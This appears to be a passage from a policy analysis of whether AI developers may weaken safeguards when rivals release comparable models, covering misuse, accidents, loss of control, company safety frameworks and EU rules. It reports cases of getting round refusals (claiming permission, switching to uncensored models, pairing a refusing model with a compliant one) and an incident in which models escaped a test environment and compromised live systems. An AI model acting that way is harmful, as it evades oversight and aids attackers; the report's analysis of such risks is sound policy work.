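Δ*T* = *n*·*s*·[*p*₁ − *d*·*p*₂ − (1 − *d*)·*p*₀].

In the example with *d* = 0.8, a rival's model that is half as useful to misusers (*p*₂ = 0.5%) increases the safeguard's reduction in total risk from 0.009 to 0.029 attacks a year. Even if every refused misuser switches to the rival's model, the safeguard still prevents 0.025 attacks a year.

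How well other models can substitute for a developer's own depends on the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the best open-weight model it could find for cyberattacks, the Chinese GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On narrow cyber tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. But in April, two other closed models had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. This gap between open-weight and leading closed models may not matter for routine crime. Risky Business' *Open weight model advances make the Mythos debate moot* argues that an unskilled hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could have automated the work just as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on the user's own machine. If that is right, a rival's release does most to undo safeguards against harms that many models can already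 assist, and least to undo those on a new ability that only the leading models have.

The value of *d* also differs between people, so an average over everyone can mislead. Suppose that novices make four of the five attempts a year that still use A's model, each with a 0.5% chance of success using the model and none without it. An expert makes the fifth, with a 3% chance using the model and 0.5% without it. The averages are still 1% and 0.1%. If only the expert switches, *d* is 0.2 by headcount, and the simple formula gives 0.036 attacks prevented by the safeguard each year. The true figure is 0.020, because the person who left was the most dangerous. If instead all the novices switch and the expert stays, the formula gives 0.009 when the true figure is 0.025. A developer therefore needs to know which misusers would leave as well as how many.

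### Two models used together

The switching formula treats models as substitutes, so that a misuser needs only one or the other. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested whether a pair of models can do what neither can do alone. They gave the difficult, harmless parts of a task to a highly capable model that refused harmful requests, and the easy, harmful parts to a weaker model that usually complied. When the task was to write software with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither got above about 3% alone.

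The tasks were artificial, another AI model graded the results, and all of the models are now old, so the 43% is a poor guide to how often a real attack would succeed today. Still, the size of the jump makes it hard to believe that models are always simple substitutes. Where models complement each other, a developer that drops its safeguard because of a rival's release gives misusers something they did not already have, even if they all know about the rival's model and can use it.

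In the same experiment, Claude 3 Opus refused the harmful requests but still contributed to the harmful result. Even a filter that blocks every harmful request is therefore not a perfect safeguard in the formula's sense, and some own risk remains. Claude 3 Opus also never succeeded at the task without a weaker partner. A rival that releases such a partner can *increase* the first developer's own risk, because own risk includes harm that the developer's model helps another model cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests another way a rival's release could increase own risk: attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

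Misusers do combine models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that had used ChatGPT to research and refine automated phishing, which they wanted to run on the Chinese model DeepSeek. A Russian influence operation had used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for another company's video model. OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that such groups may use different models at different points in their work. These cases make it doubtful that misusers typically pick one model and abandon the rest, but they do not establish that combining models did more damage than using one would have done.

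### Which models misusers choose

Investigators have found a few misusers who seem to have switched. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gained access to the files of a hacker in Zhuhai, China, after the hacker's AI agent accidentally put them online. The hacker had set up OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools but ran the automated attacks on DeepSeek, through DeepSeek's own online service. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believes the hacker used. Unit 42 infers that the Western companies' controls probably led the hacker to choose the most permissive model. The automated attacks did not fully compromise any target, but the hacker broke into several organisations by conventional means. This hacker switched but got little from the substitute, so most of the harm belongs under *p*₀ in the formula.

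A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) is harder to classify. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's wider work involved locally run DeepSeek and Qwen models, but OpenAI does not say that either was used to plan this campaign. The user may have switched to a rival's model or written the plan without AI. Either would reduce the effect of OpenAI's refusal on total risk, but only switching involves a rival.

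Criminals also talk about switching models. SecurityBrief UK describes a threat report that found repeated complaints on criminal forums about the safeguards in Claude, Grok and ChatGPT. One post called GPT models "unusable for a long time now". According to the report, preferences were moving towards open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. However, forum recommendations are weaker evidence than records of what criminals actually do, which show a rather different pattern.

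Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this* analyses prompt logs and other files that hackers had left exposed. One hacker switched from a model that refused a task to an uncensored version, which completed it. Most had no need to switch, because they could persuade their model by simply claiming to have permission. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the same research shows hackers of all skill levels using mostly closed models. However, the sample favours closed models because Talos looked for logs left by tools such as Claude Code and Gemini, so hackers who ran open-weight models with other software were less likely to be included.

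The security company CrowdStrike studied four other hacking groups active between May and August 2026 and found that they mostly used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models. This account is third-hand, taken from Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which relies on a WIRED report, and four groups is a very small sample. But it fits the developers' own records. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cyber misuse rules between March 2025 and March 2026, and stripped open-weight models were available throughout that period.

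This doesn't show that *d* is low, because *d* describes what misusers do after a refusal, and most of the people in these records got what they wanted. Their behaviour is better evidence about the quality of the substitutes. Many misusers deceived a guarded model when they could have downloaded an unguarded one for free, so they presumably thought the guarded model was better or easier to use. That suggests that *p*₂ is often below *p*₁, at least in their judgment. A developer's own records contain almost no evidence about misusers who left after a refusal, because the developer no longer sees them. For cyberattacks, the evidence supports a value of *d* somewhere between zero and one, but no source here measures it. Applying a figure from cyberattacks to biological or chemical weapons would be a guess, because attempts are rarer and a misuser may need much more help.

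Some misusers may switch between models from the same company. Anthropic says that all the cyber misuse in its September 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards against it. Perhaps misusers tried the stronger models and fell back on the others, although price, limited access or undetected misuse could also explain the pattern. If they did fall back, the harm still counts toward Anthropic's own-undertaking risk. A safeguard on one model then lowers own risk by less than *n*·*s*·*p*₁, because the developer has to count the harm that refused misusers do with its other products.

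### Accidents

An accident here is harm from a model behaving in a way its developer did not intend. Williams and colleagues give the examples of harmful health advice and chatbots that worsen a user's mental illness. They expect such harm to grow with the number of people exposed, so that total risk rises when a second developer weakens its safeguards to match the first.

Let *u* be the number of people who use A's model, and let *h*₁ and *h*₀ be the yearly chance that the model seriously harms one of them without and with a safeguard. Nobody moves to a rival in search of worse advice, so *D* is zero and

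Δ*T* = Δ*O* = *u*·(*h*₁ − *h*₀).

Suppose that A has ten million users, that its model seriously harms one user in a million each year, and that a safeguard would prevent 80% of these cases. The safeguard then prevents eight cases a year on either measure. If a rival takes half of A's users, the safeguard prevents four on either measure. If the rival attracts only new users, the figure stays at eight, because other people's use of a worse product doesn't reduce the risk to A's users.

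The two measures can differ slightly if the safeguard drives users away. Suppose A is down to five million users and the safeguard annoys 10% of them into switching to the rival, whose model still harms one user in a million a year. A's own risk falls from 5 cases a year to 0.9, a reduction of 4.1. The users who left suffer 0.5 cases a year at the rival, which cancels about an eighth of that benefit, so total risk falls by 3.6. The same effect occurs when a fare rise moves rail passengers onto the roads.

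Some harms lie between accident and misuse. Williams and colleagues count help with a suicide attempt as an accident risk, but if one chatbot directs a person in crisis towards support, that person might open another. The developer would then have to estimate *d*, as it does for misuse. It has no good reason to assume that someone in distress would look for an alternative as persistently as a professional criminal.

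A rival's weak model can even make A's safeguard more valuable. If a hospital keeps the rival's system as a backup for A's, patients are harmed only when both fail, so a less reliable backup makes each failure of A's system more likely to harm them. Tse and colleagues warn that many products may rest on a few open-weight models and inherit the same flaws, which could make them fail together. If A's product and the backup shared such a flaw, the backup would be more likely to fail when A's product did.

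### Loss of control

A developer loses control of a model when the model acts against the developer's intentions and the developer cannot promptly stop it. Cisco Talos mentions a limited incident of this kind, disclosed by Hugging Face and OpenAI, in which models broke out of a test environment during an evaluation with relaxed safeguards and compromised live systems. No misuser was involved, so nobody could have switched to a rival's model. Preventing such an incident lowers own risk and total risk by the same amount, whether or not a rival has released a model.

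The arithmetic changes slightly for a catastrophe so large that it could happen only once. Suppose developers A and B each independently have a 1% chance of causing one. The chance that neither does is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, so the total risk is 1.99%. Without A it would be 1%, so A's marginal share is 0.99%. That share was 1% before B released its model, while A's own risk was 1% both before and after.

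In general, if the two chances are *q*ₐ and *q*ᵦ, A's own risk is *q*ₐ and its marginal share is *q*ₐ·(1 − *q*ᵦ). A safeguard that cuts A's risk from 1% to 0.2% lowers own risk by 0.8 percentage points and total risk by 0.792. A's marginal share would fall by half only if B had a 50% chance of causing the catastrophe. In the misuse example, the existence of a comparable rival model alone cut Δ*T* by nine-tenths. With loss of control, B's model reduces what A adds to the total only in cases where B causes the catastrophe.

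The assumption of independence may be wrong, because the two companies probably train their models in similar ways and both might fail for the same reason. If B's model would also escape in half of the cases in which A's does, the total is 1.5% and A's marginal share is 0.5%. If the two would always fail together, A's marginal share is zero. A developer could base a version of the rival's-release argument on this overlap, but it would have to claim that the rival is about to cause a catastrophe in the same circumstances in which its own model would, and explain why it was releasing a model with that flaw.

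Interaction between the models could instead make A add more to total risk than its own 1%. This would happen if B's model were dangerous only when A's was also at large. Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped models might amplify one another's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies, which would make them harder to control than any one alone. There is little evidence about how likely this is. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they find no substantial evidence that open-weight release makes it worse than proprietary release. For now, then, A has no clear reason to treat a rival's open-weight model differently from a closed one in this calculation.

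## How AI companies compare their models with rivals' models

For now, the rules on when a developer may relax a safeguard because of a rival come mostly from companies' own safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company would then apply. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) refer, openly or by implication, to the risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. Rivals' models are only one of several baselines that companies use to measure added risk.

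### Four baselines

Williams and colleagues list four things a developer can compare its model with: human performance on the same tasks, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. A developer can also compare its model with a world without AI models.

Suppose a novice's chance of completing a harmful project is 0.1% without AI, 0.2% with the best models of 2023, 0.6% with a developer's previous model, 0.9% with a rival's current model and 1.0% with the developer's new one. The new model then adds 0.9 percentage points compared with no AI, 0.8 compared with the 2023 models, 0.4 compared with its predecessor and 0.1 compared with the rival's model. A company that strengthens its safeguards only when a model adds at least 0.5 points would do so if it used either of the first two comparisons, but not if it used either of the last two.

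The gap between the baselines also widens over time. If every current model improves by 0.4 points over the next year, the comparison with the rival still gives 0.1 and the comparison with the predecessor still gives 0.4, but the comparison with 2023 gives 1.2. Williams and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that using marginal risk could lead to this kind of "risk creep".

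A baseline fixed at a past date avoids the problem. Williams and colleagues cite the Forum and a 2025 paper by Alaga and Chen for this approach. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, contains an example. It sets a threshold for models that could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. A footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release in 2026 therefore cannot change whether an Anthropic model crosses this threshold.

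The same policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research shows that comparing progress with the pace before AI can give a different result from comparing it with the pace without AI. Anthropic treats the threshold as crossed if the pace of progress is double the fastest it sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and if automation is a plausible cause. If AI systems used to improve ninefold in a year, on a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, a doubled pace would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year. In July, Anthropic added that a steady overall pace would not count, even if it estimated that progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools, because such a trend might continue without accelerating. If Anthropic instead compared progress with what it would be without those tools, the same facts could cross the threshold.

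A rival's release does not affect a comparison between a model and humans, but such a comparison measures ability, which is only one factor in the expected harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026, the first in a series on catastrophic risks from its models, includes a test on the creative engineering of harmless organisms. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.603, while people with PhDs scored 0.14. Anthropic called the test a weak signal and judged that the model could not yet help a well-resourced team to produce novel weapons.

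A comparison with the company's own previous model covers only the company's own undertaking, since it tracks how own risk changes from one release to the next. Anthropic, for example, promises to publish extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. Zvi Mowshowitz gives another example in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the company's August 2026 report. Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" as somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 model, but without a jump as large as the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. This comparison indicates the relative size of the latest step in capability, but not how dangerous the model is.

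Other industries also compare new risks with existing ones, usually to stop safety from getting worse. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, after its French initials, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They note that people in virus research do sometimes reason as the AI companies do. If several laboratories already work with a virus, the added risk from one more may seem fairly low. Those laboratories, however, work under strict regulatory oversight.

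### What a rival's model can change

The six companies differ in which decisions they let a rival's model influence. The table gives five companies' clauses as of October 2025, and Anthropic's at three stages.

| Framework | What a rival's model can affect | Quantity that matters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The level of safeguards | Marginal share of the safeguard |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Mainly the level of security against theft | Marginal share of the safeguard |
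| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model counts as critically dangerous | Marginal share of the model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Whether a model has a dangerous capability | Marginal share of the model |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Possibly the same | Marginal share of the model |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Any restriction, in an extreme emergency | Total risk |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | The level of safeguards | Marginal share, with a promise to acknowledge total risk |
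| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether to continue development and deployment | Own risk and marginal share |

OpenAI has the most detailed clause, which was absent from its first Preparedness Framework in 2023 and added in the second in April 2025. If another developer builds or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability (OpenAI's two levels of dangerous ability) without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards for that type of capability. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

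The condition about overall risk tests Δ*T*. In the earlier invented example with a rival and 80% switching, developer A's dropping its safeguard would raise total risk from 0.091 to 0.10 successful attacks a year. OpenAI does not define "meaningfully", so it could argue either way about whether this increase of about 10% is meaningful. A's own risk would rise from zero to 0.05 attacks a year, but OpenAI's clause would not require A to count that increase.

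OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits how far its safeguards can fall, but that limit falls whenever the other developer's safeguards do. If two companies both kept such a promise, they could not push each other's safeguards lower, because the company with weaker safeguards could not justify a cut by pointing to the company with stronger ones. A third company that had made no such promise could still cause both to lower their safeguards.

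Google DeepMind first wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision, under which it may lower the recommended level of security for a model whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This is sound for some thefts, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a similar one is free to download. But Google DeepMind also writes that certain safeguards would effectively reduce risk for society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". That is too strong, because a misuse filter still reduces total risk somewhat unless all the users it blocks switch to another developer's model, and the effect of safeguards against loss of control does not depend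 on whether users switch.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison earlier, when they decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios, and treats a model as critical only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this test has the odd result that a critical model stops being critical once another company releases a model that is enough for the same attack. Neither model is then critical, because without one, the attack could still happen using the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

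They describe a similar puzzle about a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each operator liable for failing to protect the worker. Unlike the office worker in *Sienkiewicz*, whose factory added to her risk, this worker would have been no safer if only one mine had taken precautions.

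Microsoft considers how much a model adds to currently available tools and information, including open-weight models, so its baseline rises as more capable open models are released. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". "Existing tools" could include a rival's model, but Amazon does not say so.

Williams and colleagues report no case in which one of the six companies had used its clause by October 2025. OpenAI promises to announce any use of its clause, but the passages that Williams and colleagues quote from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon contain no such promise. Outsiders might never notice if Meta, Microsoft or Amazon used its clause, because the company would conclude that its model had not reached the threshold, and no safeguard would visibly disappear.

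### Anthropic's change of principle

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, in a situation where AI would help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities. The policy justified loosening a restriction as a way to prevent a disaster that someone else was about to cause, not on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution would be too small to matter.

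Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the US government to regulate. The clause could apply before the other developer had released anything, since being on track to pass the threshold was enough.

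Anthropic (2026) replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026. The comparison with rivals, which had been an exception in the old policy, became part of the reasoning behind the new one. Anthropic says it had previously committed to bringing the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever others did. It now thinks that society should care about "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". It argues that if a single developer paused to improve safety while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

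Version 3 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Version 3 recommends that once AI can automate research, developers be able to show that even a team backed by a leading state could not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing their models. Anthropic will not commit to meeting these recommendations on its own.

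This argument concerns Anthropic's presence at the front of the industry, and so its own marginal share, *M*, whereas the argument about switching concerns a single safeguard. It is a reason not to stop developing models, but not a reason to leave out a filter that the company can afford to run while it continues. Anthropic's plans fit that distinction. It promises to maintain or improve its present safeguards against chemical and biological weapons of known types, and expects to do so whatever its competitors do. Version 3.4 no longer contains the 2024 permission to lower required safeguards if a rival has none.

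In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company was founded on the idea that it could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. For this to be true, *M* must be negative, which means Anthropic must reduce the risk from everyone else by more than its own risk. Amodei expects this to happen because other companies copy safety techniques and compete for employees who care about responsible practices. He says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

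Amodei also recognises that a leading company can pull others towards better practice but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's August report discusses several ways this happens. Other developers train their models on Claude's output, use Claude in their own work and learn from Anthropic's research, and its commercial success attracts investment. He adds that competitors push harder when they are behind. All of these increase the risk that arises through others, so they count against *M* being negative.

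Nobody has measured either effect, and Amodei's main evidence is his own experience of recruitment. Anthropic concludes in its reports that continued development passes a cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz sees some merit in the benefits it lists, such as supporting safety legislation and publishing information about risks, but thinks the company cannot be objective about this. An error in this conclusion would matter more than an error about a single filter, because Anthropic can use the same argument to justify every model it builds.

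### What Anthropic must disclose and who must approve

Version 3.4 requires a Risk Report every three to six months. In the report, Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses significant risks "in absolute terms", even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. The company must also assess, for each type of catastrophe, the risk that remains after its safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

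If Anthropic finds that systems such as its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal risk argument plays a "major role", the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, as well as the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

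Anthropic's February report gives "absolute risk" an unusual definition, the risk there would be across the industry if all AI developers had models and practices like Anthropic's. This differs from both own risk and actual total risk. If there were five developers and Anthropic's own risk were 0.01 attacks a year, absolute risk in this sense would be about 0.05, ignoring interactions between developers. A careless rival would raise the actual total but would not change that figure. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic uses "remaining absolute risk" for the risk left after its own safeguards, which is close to own risk. Under either meaning, a rival's release cannot by itself make Anthropic's models look safer.

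Version 3.4 therefore requires more disclosure than the other companies' clauses, but it is more permissive about the final decision, because a high absolute risk does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower in light of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Rivals' risks may well be unavoidable from Anthropic's point of view, but a rival that reasoned the same way would treat Anthropic's risk as unavoidable too, and each could use the other's risk to justify continuing.

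The strictest commitments in Anthropic's appendix on competitors concern "highly capable" models, those it concludes have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety argument, it must match or exceed their overall risk reduction, again delaying if necessary.

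Neither commitment covers the case that matters most here, in which a competitor has a comparable model and weak safeguards. They also do not apply if Anthropic cannot tell what its competitors are doing. The appendix says the company would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but this is a statement of intent. A competitor's conduct can raise Anthropic's standard as well as lower it, because Anthropic promises a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar or lower cost, though it would not necessarily delay a model for this.

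### Whether Anthropic has relied on the comparison

Anthropic does not seem to have needed the marginal argument in either of its main Risk Reports so far. In February 2026 it rated the risk from sabotage by its models, automated research and known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low, and the risk from novel weapons as low but with substantial uncertainty. It said the rating for known weapons held for both marginal and absolute risk. In August, according to Mowshowitz, it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those acting on goals their developer did not intend) from very low to low, and also rated the risk from automated research and biological weapons as low. The extra duties begin only when absolute risk across the industry is high, so these ratings would not have triggered them.

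Anthropic produces the ratings, however, and outsiders have questioned them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the February finding on automated research at Anthropic's invitation and with access to unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low". METR (2026) also objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. These objections do not prove that the risk was high, but if a rating is too low, Anthropic avoids both the analysis of competitors and the vote by the Board and the Trust.

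Anthropic can also change the thresholds. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* lists changes made since February to the thresholds for automated research and novel weapons. Mowshowitz accepts the new wording on research but worries that the new wording on weapons is too narrow, because it covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts. He expects leading developers to adjust a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and thinks they should need much better reasons to do so while a decision is pending.

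The appendix on competitors became more relevant in November. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors in a 10 November filing that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. A company that expects this from its future models may well be about to develop a "highly capable" one, in which case its obligation to delay depends on what it knows about its competitors.

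On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic had declined in February to promise this kind of unilateral restraint, but the pause does not contradict its policy, since the company clarified in April that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. The pause does not mean that Anthropic has stopped development, a step Amodei calls infeasible and undesirable. It shows that Anthropic can hold back a release without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

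### Checking a rival's model

According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wanted to relax a safeguard would have to establish that the rival's model has passed the relevant capability threshold, that it lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. They note that the companies do not explain in their frameworks how they would establish any of these points.

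Companies find it hard to judge whether even their own models have reached a capability threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model required its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards. In February 2026 it wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had passed its threshold for AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. To assess a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on published results that are incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests.

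A company that overestimates the danger of its own model adds safeguards it does not need, which is roughly the risk Anthropic accepted with Claude Opus 4, but overestimating the danger of a rival's model may lead it to remove safeguards that people do need. A cautious company would therefore assume that its own model is dangerous, and that a rival's model is no substitute for it, until it has evidence otherwise.

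A company can sometimes get good evidence about a rival's model. Anyone with the right hardware can test an open-weight model directly, as AISI did with GLM-5.2. OpenAI and Anthropic have also collaborated on testing each other's models. A closed model is much harder to assess if its developer does not cooperate, because its filters may hide what the model could do without them.

The second step concerns those filters, which a company may underestimate. Competitors may keep safeguards secret for commercial or security reasons. Some safeguards, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, are hard to detect from the finished model's behaviour. Two companies may also use different techniques to achieve the same effect. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work.

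Anthropic provided an example in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were missing from those exchanges for eleven months. Mowshowitz attributes the gap to a label that marked the contractors' traffic as internal use, and puts the number of people involved at roughly 50,000. If a developer can overlook a gap of this size in its own safeguards, a competitor is unlikely to describe them accurately from outside. A competitor relying on Anthropic's public descriptions would have thought the filters covered more than they did, so companies can overestimate a rival's safeguards as well as underestimate them. Assessing safeguards is much easier for open-weight models, because users can remove the built-in ones and the developer cannot put them back.

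OpenAI needs this information for two of its conditions. It must know that the other developer's safeguards are weaker before it can relax its own, and how much weaker they are so that it can keep its own stronger. If it underestimates the other developer's safeguards, it could unknowingly break its promise to be more protective.

At the third step, the company must decide what counts as a "meaningful" increase in total risk, or a "small" one in Anthropic's earlier wording. Neither company gives a figure. The company must then work out which safeguards it can reduce, and by how much, without exceeding that limit. For misuse, it must estimate how many refused users would switch to a rival's model and how well that model would serve them. No company has published such estimates. For accidents and loss of control, the argument mostly fails.

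All three findings must be correct. If a company were 80% confident in each and its errors were independent, it would have about a 51% chance of being right about all of them. The errors would probably not be independent. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors', and that commercial pressure could strengthen both tendencies. Expensive safeguards put a company at a disadvantage, and the people who judge whether a safeguard has become pointless would work for the company that saves money by dropping it. None of the six gives this disadvantage as a reason for its clause.

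Even with accurate assessments, the least careful company can set the standard for the rest if several companies tie their safeguards to those of their competitors. Meta also weighs a model's benefits against its risks when it decides how to release a model below its critical threshold. Williams and colleagues point out that such a release could then lead other companies to lower their own safeguards. Those companies would not have weighed the benefits of Meta's model themselves.

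Relaxing a safeguard might also create legal trouble. Williams and colleagues observe that a company that installs a safeguard has acknowledged the risk. It therefore could not easily claim later that the harm was unforeseeable. Under British health and safety law, the company would find it harder to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, because it had been doing more until its rival released a model.

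## Which risk AI laws and codes tell developers to assess

Laws, as well as company frameworks, now set rules on how a developer may compare its model with a rival's. The European Union and California already regulate the largest developers, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. None of these laws uses the terms own risk and total risk, but each law's definitions are closer to one or the other.

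This section tests each law and code on the same case. Developer A's model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a chemical weapon. No textbook or website contains this guidance, but rival B's model already gives it to anyone who asks. A has a filter that blocks such requests and wants to switch it off.

### The EU's definition of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the Act's definition, reproduced in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. High-impact capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models.

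The simplest version of A's argument fails because the duty covers models that "match" the most advanced ones. If B's model is exactly as capable as A's, both companies still have the duty. Under Meta's "uniquely enable" test, neither model would count as critical.

A has a better argument if B's model is far ahead, because A's model may then no longer match the most advanced ones. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter ask the European Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They drafted the chapter assuming that it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers.

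A would still be subject to the Act's presumption that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations carries systemic risk. B's releases don't change that threshold. The experts warn that hundreds of models may soon exceed it, and they want a quick way for providers to contest the presumption.

Under Article 55, as set out in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level" that "may stem from" the development, marketing or use of these models. "Stem from" refers to the source of a risk, much as "thereby" does in the British Act of 1974, and so suggests own risk. "At Union level" could be read as either the size a risk must reach or the total risk from all providers. The first reading is more plausible, since no provider could mitigate the risks from everyone's models.

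### What the Code of Practice adds

Providers can choose to follow the Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties, though doing so is not conclusive proof. The Code's wording is closer to own-undertaking risk than the Act's is. A signatory must decide whether the systemic risks "stemming from the model are acceptable", and may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if they are.

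Unlike ALARP, the Code does not let a signatory excuse an unacceptable risk by showing that a safeguard would be grossly expensive. But it has no general rule that a signatory must keep reducing a risk that is already acceptable.

The signatory must also find the "overall systemic risk" acceptable, but the Code does not define that phrase. In context, it more likely means all the risks from the signatory's model taken together than the total risk from all developers. If it meant the total, another developer's careless release could stop the signatory from releasing even a very safe model.

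The Code requires signatories to look at other companies' models, but mostly as evidence about their own. They may study what other models on the market can do, and they must consider how their model might interact with others. A serious incident with a similar model can also oblige them to reassess theirs.

A rival's weak safeguards do not lower the standard A must meet either. The Code defines "best practice" as the methods that providers accept as best at assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and "state of the art" as going beyond that. Signatories will often have to meet the higher standard, so careful competitors can raise what A must do.

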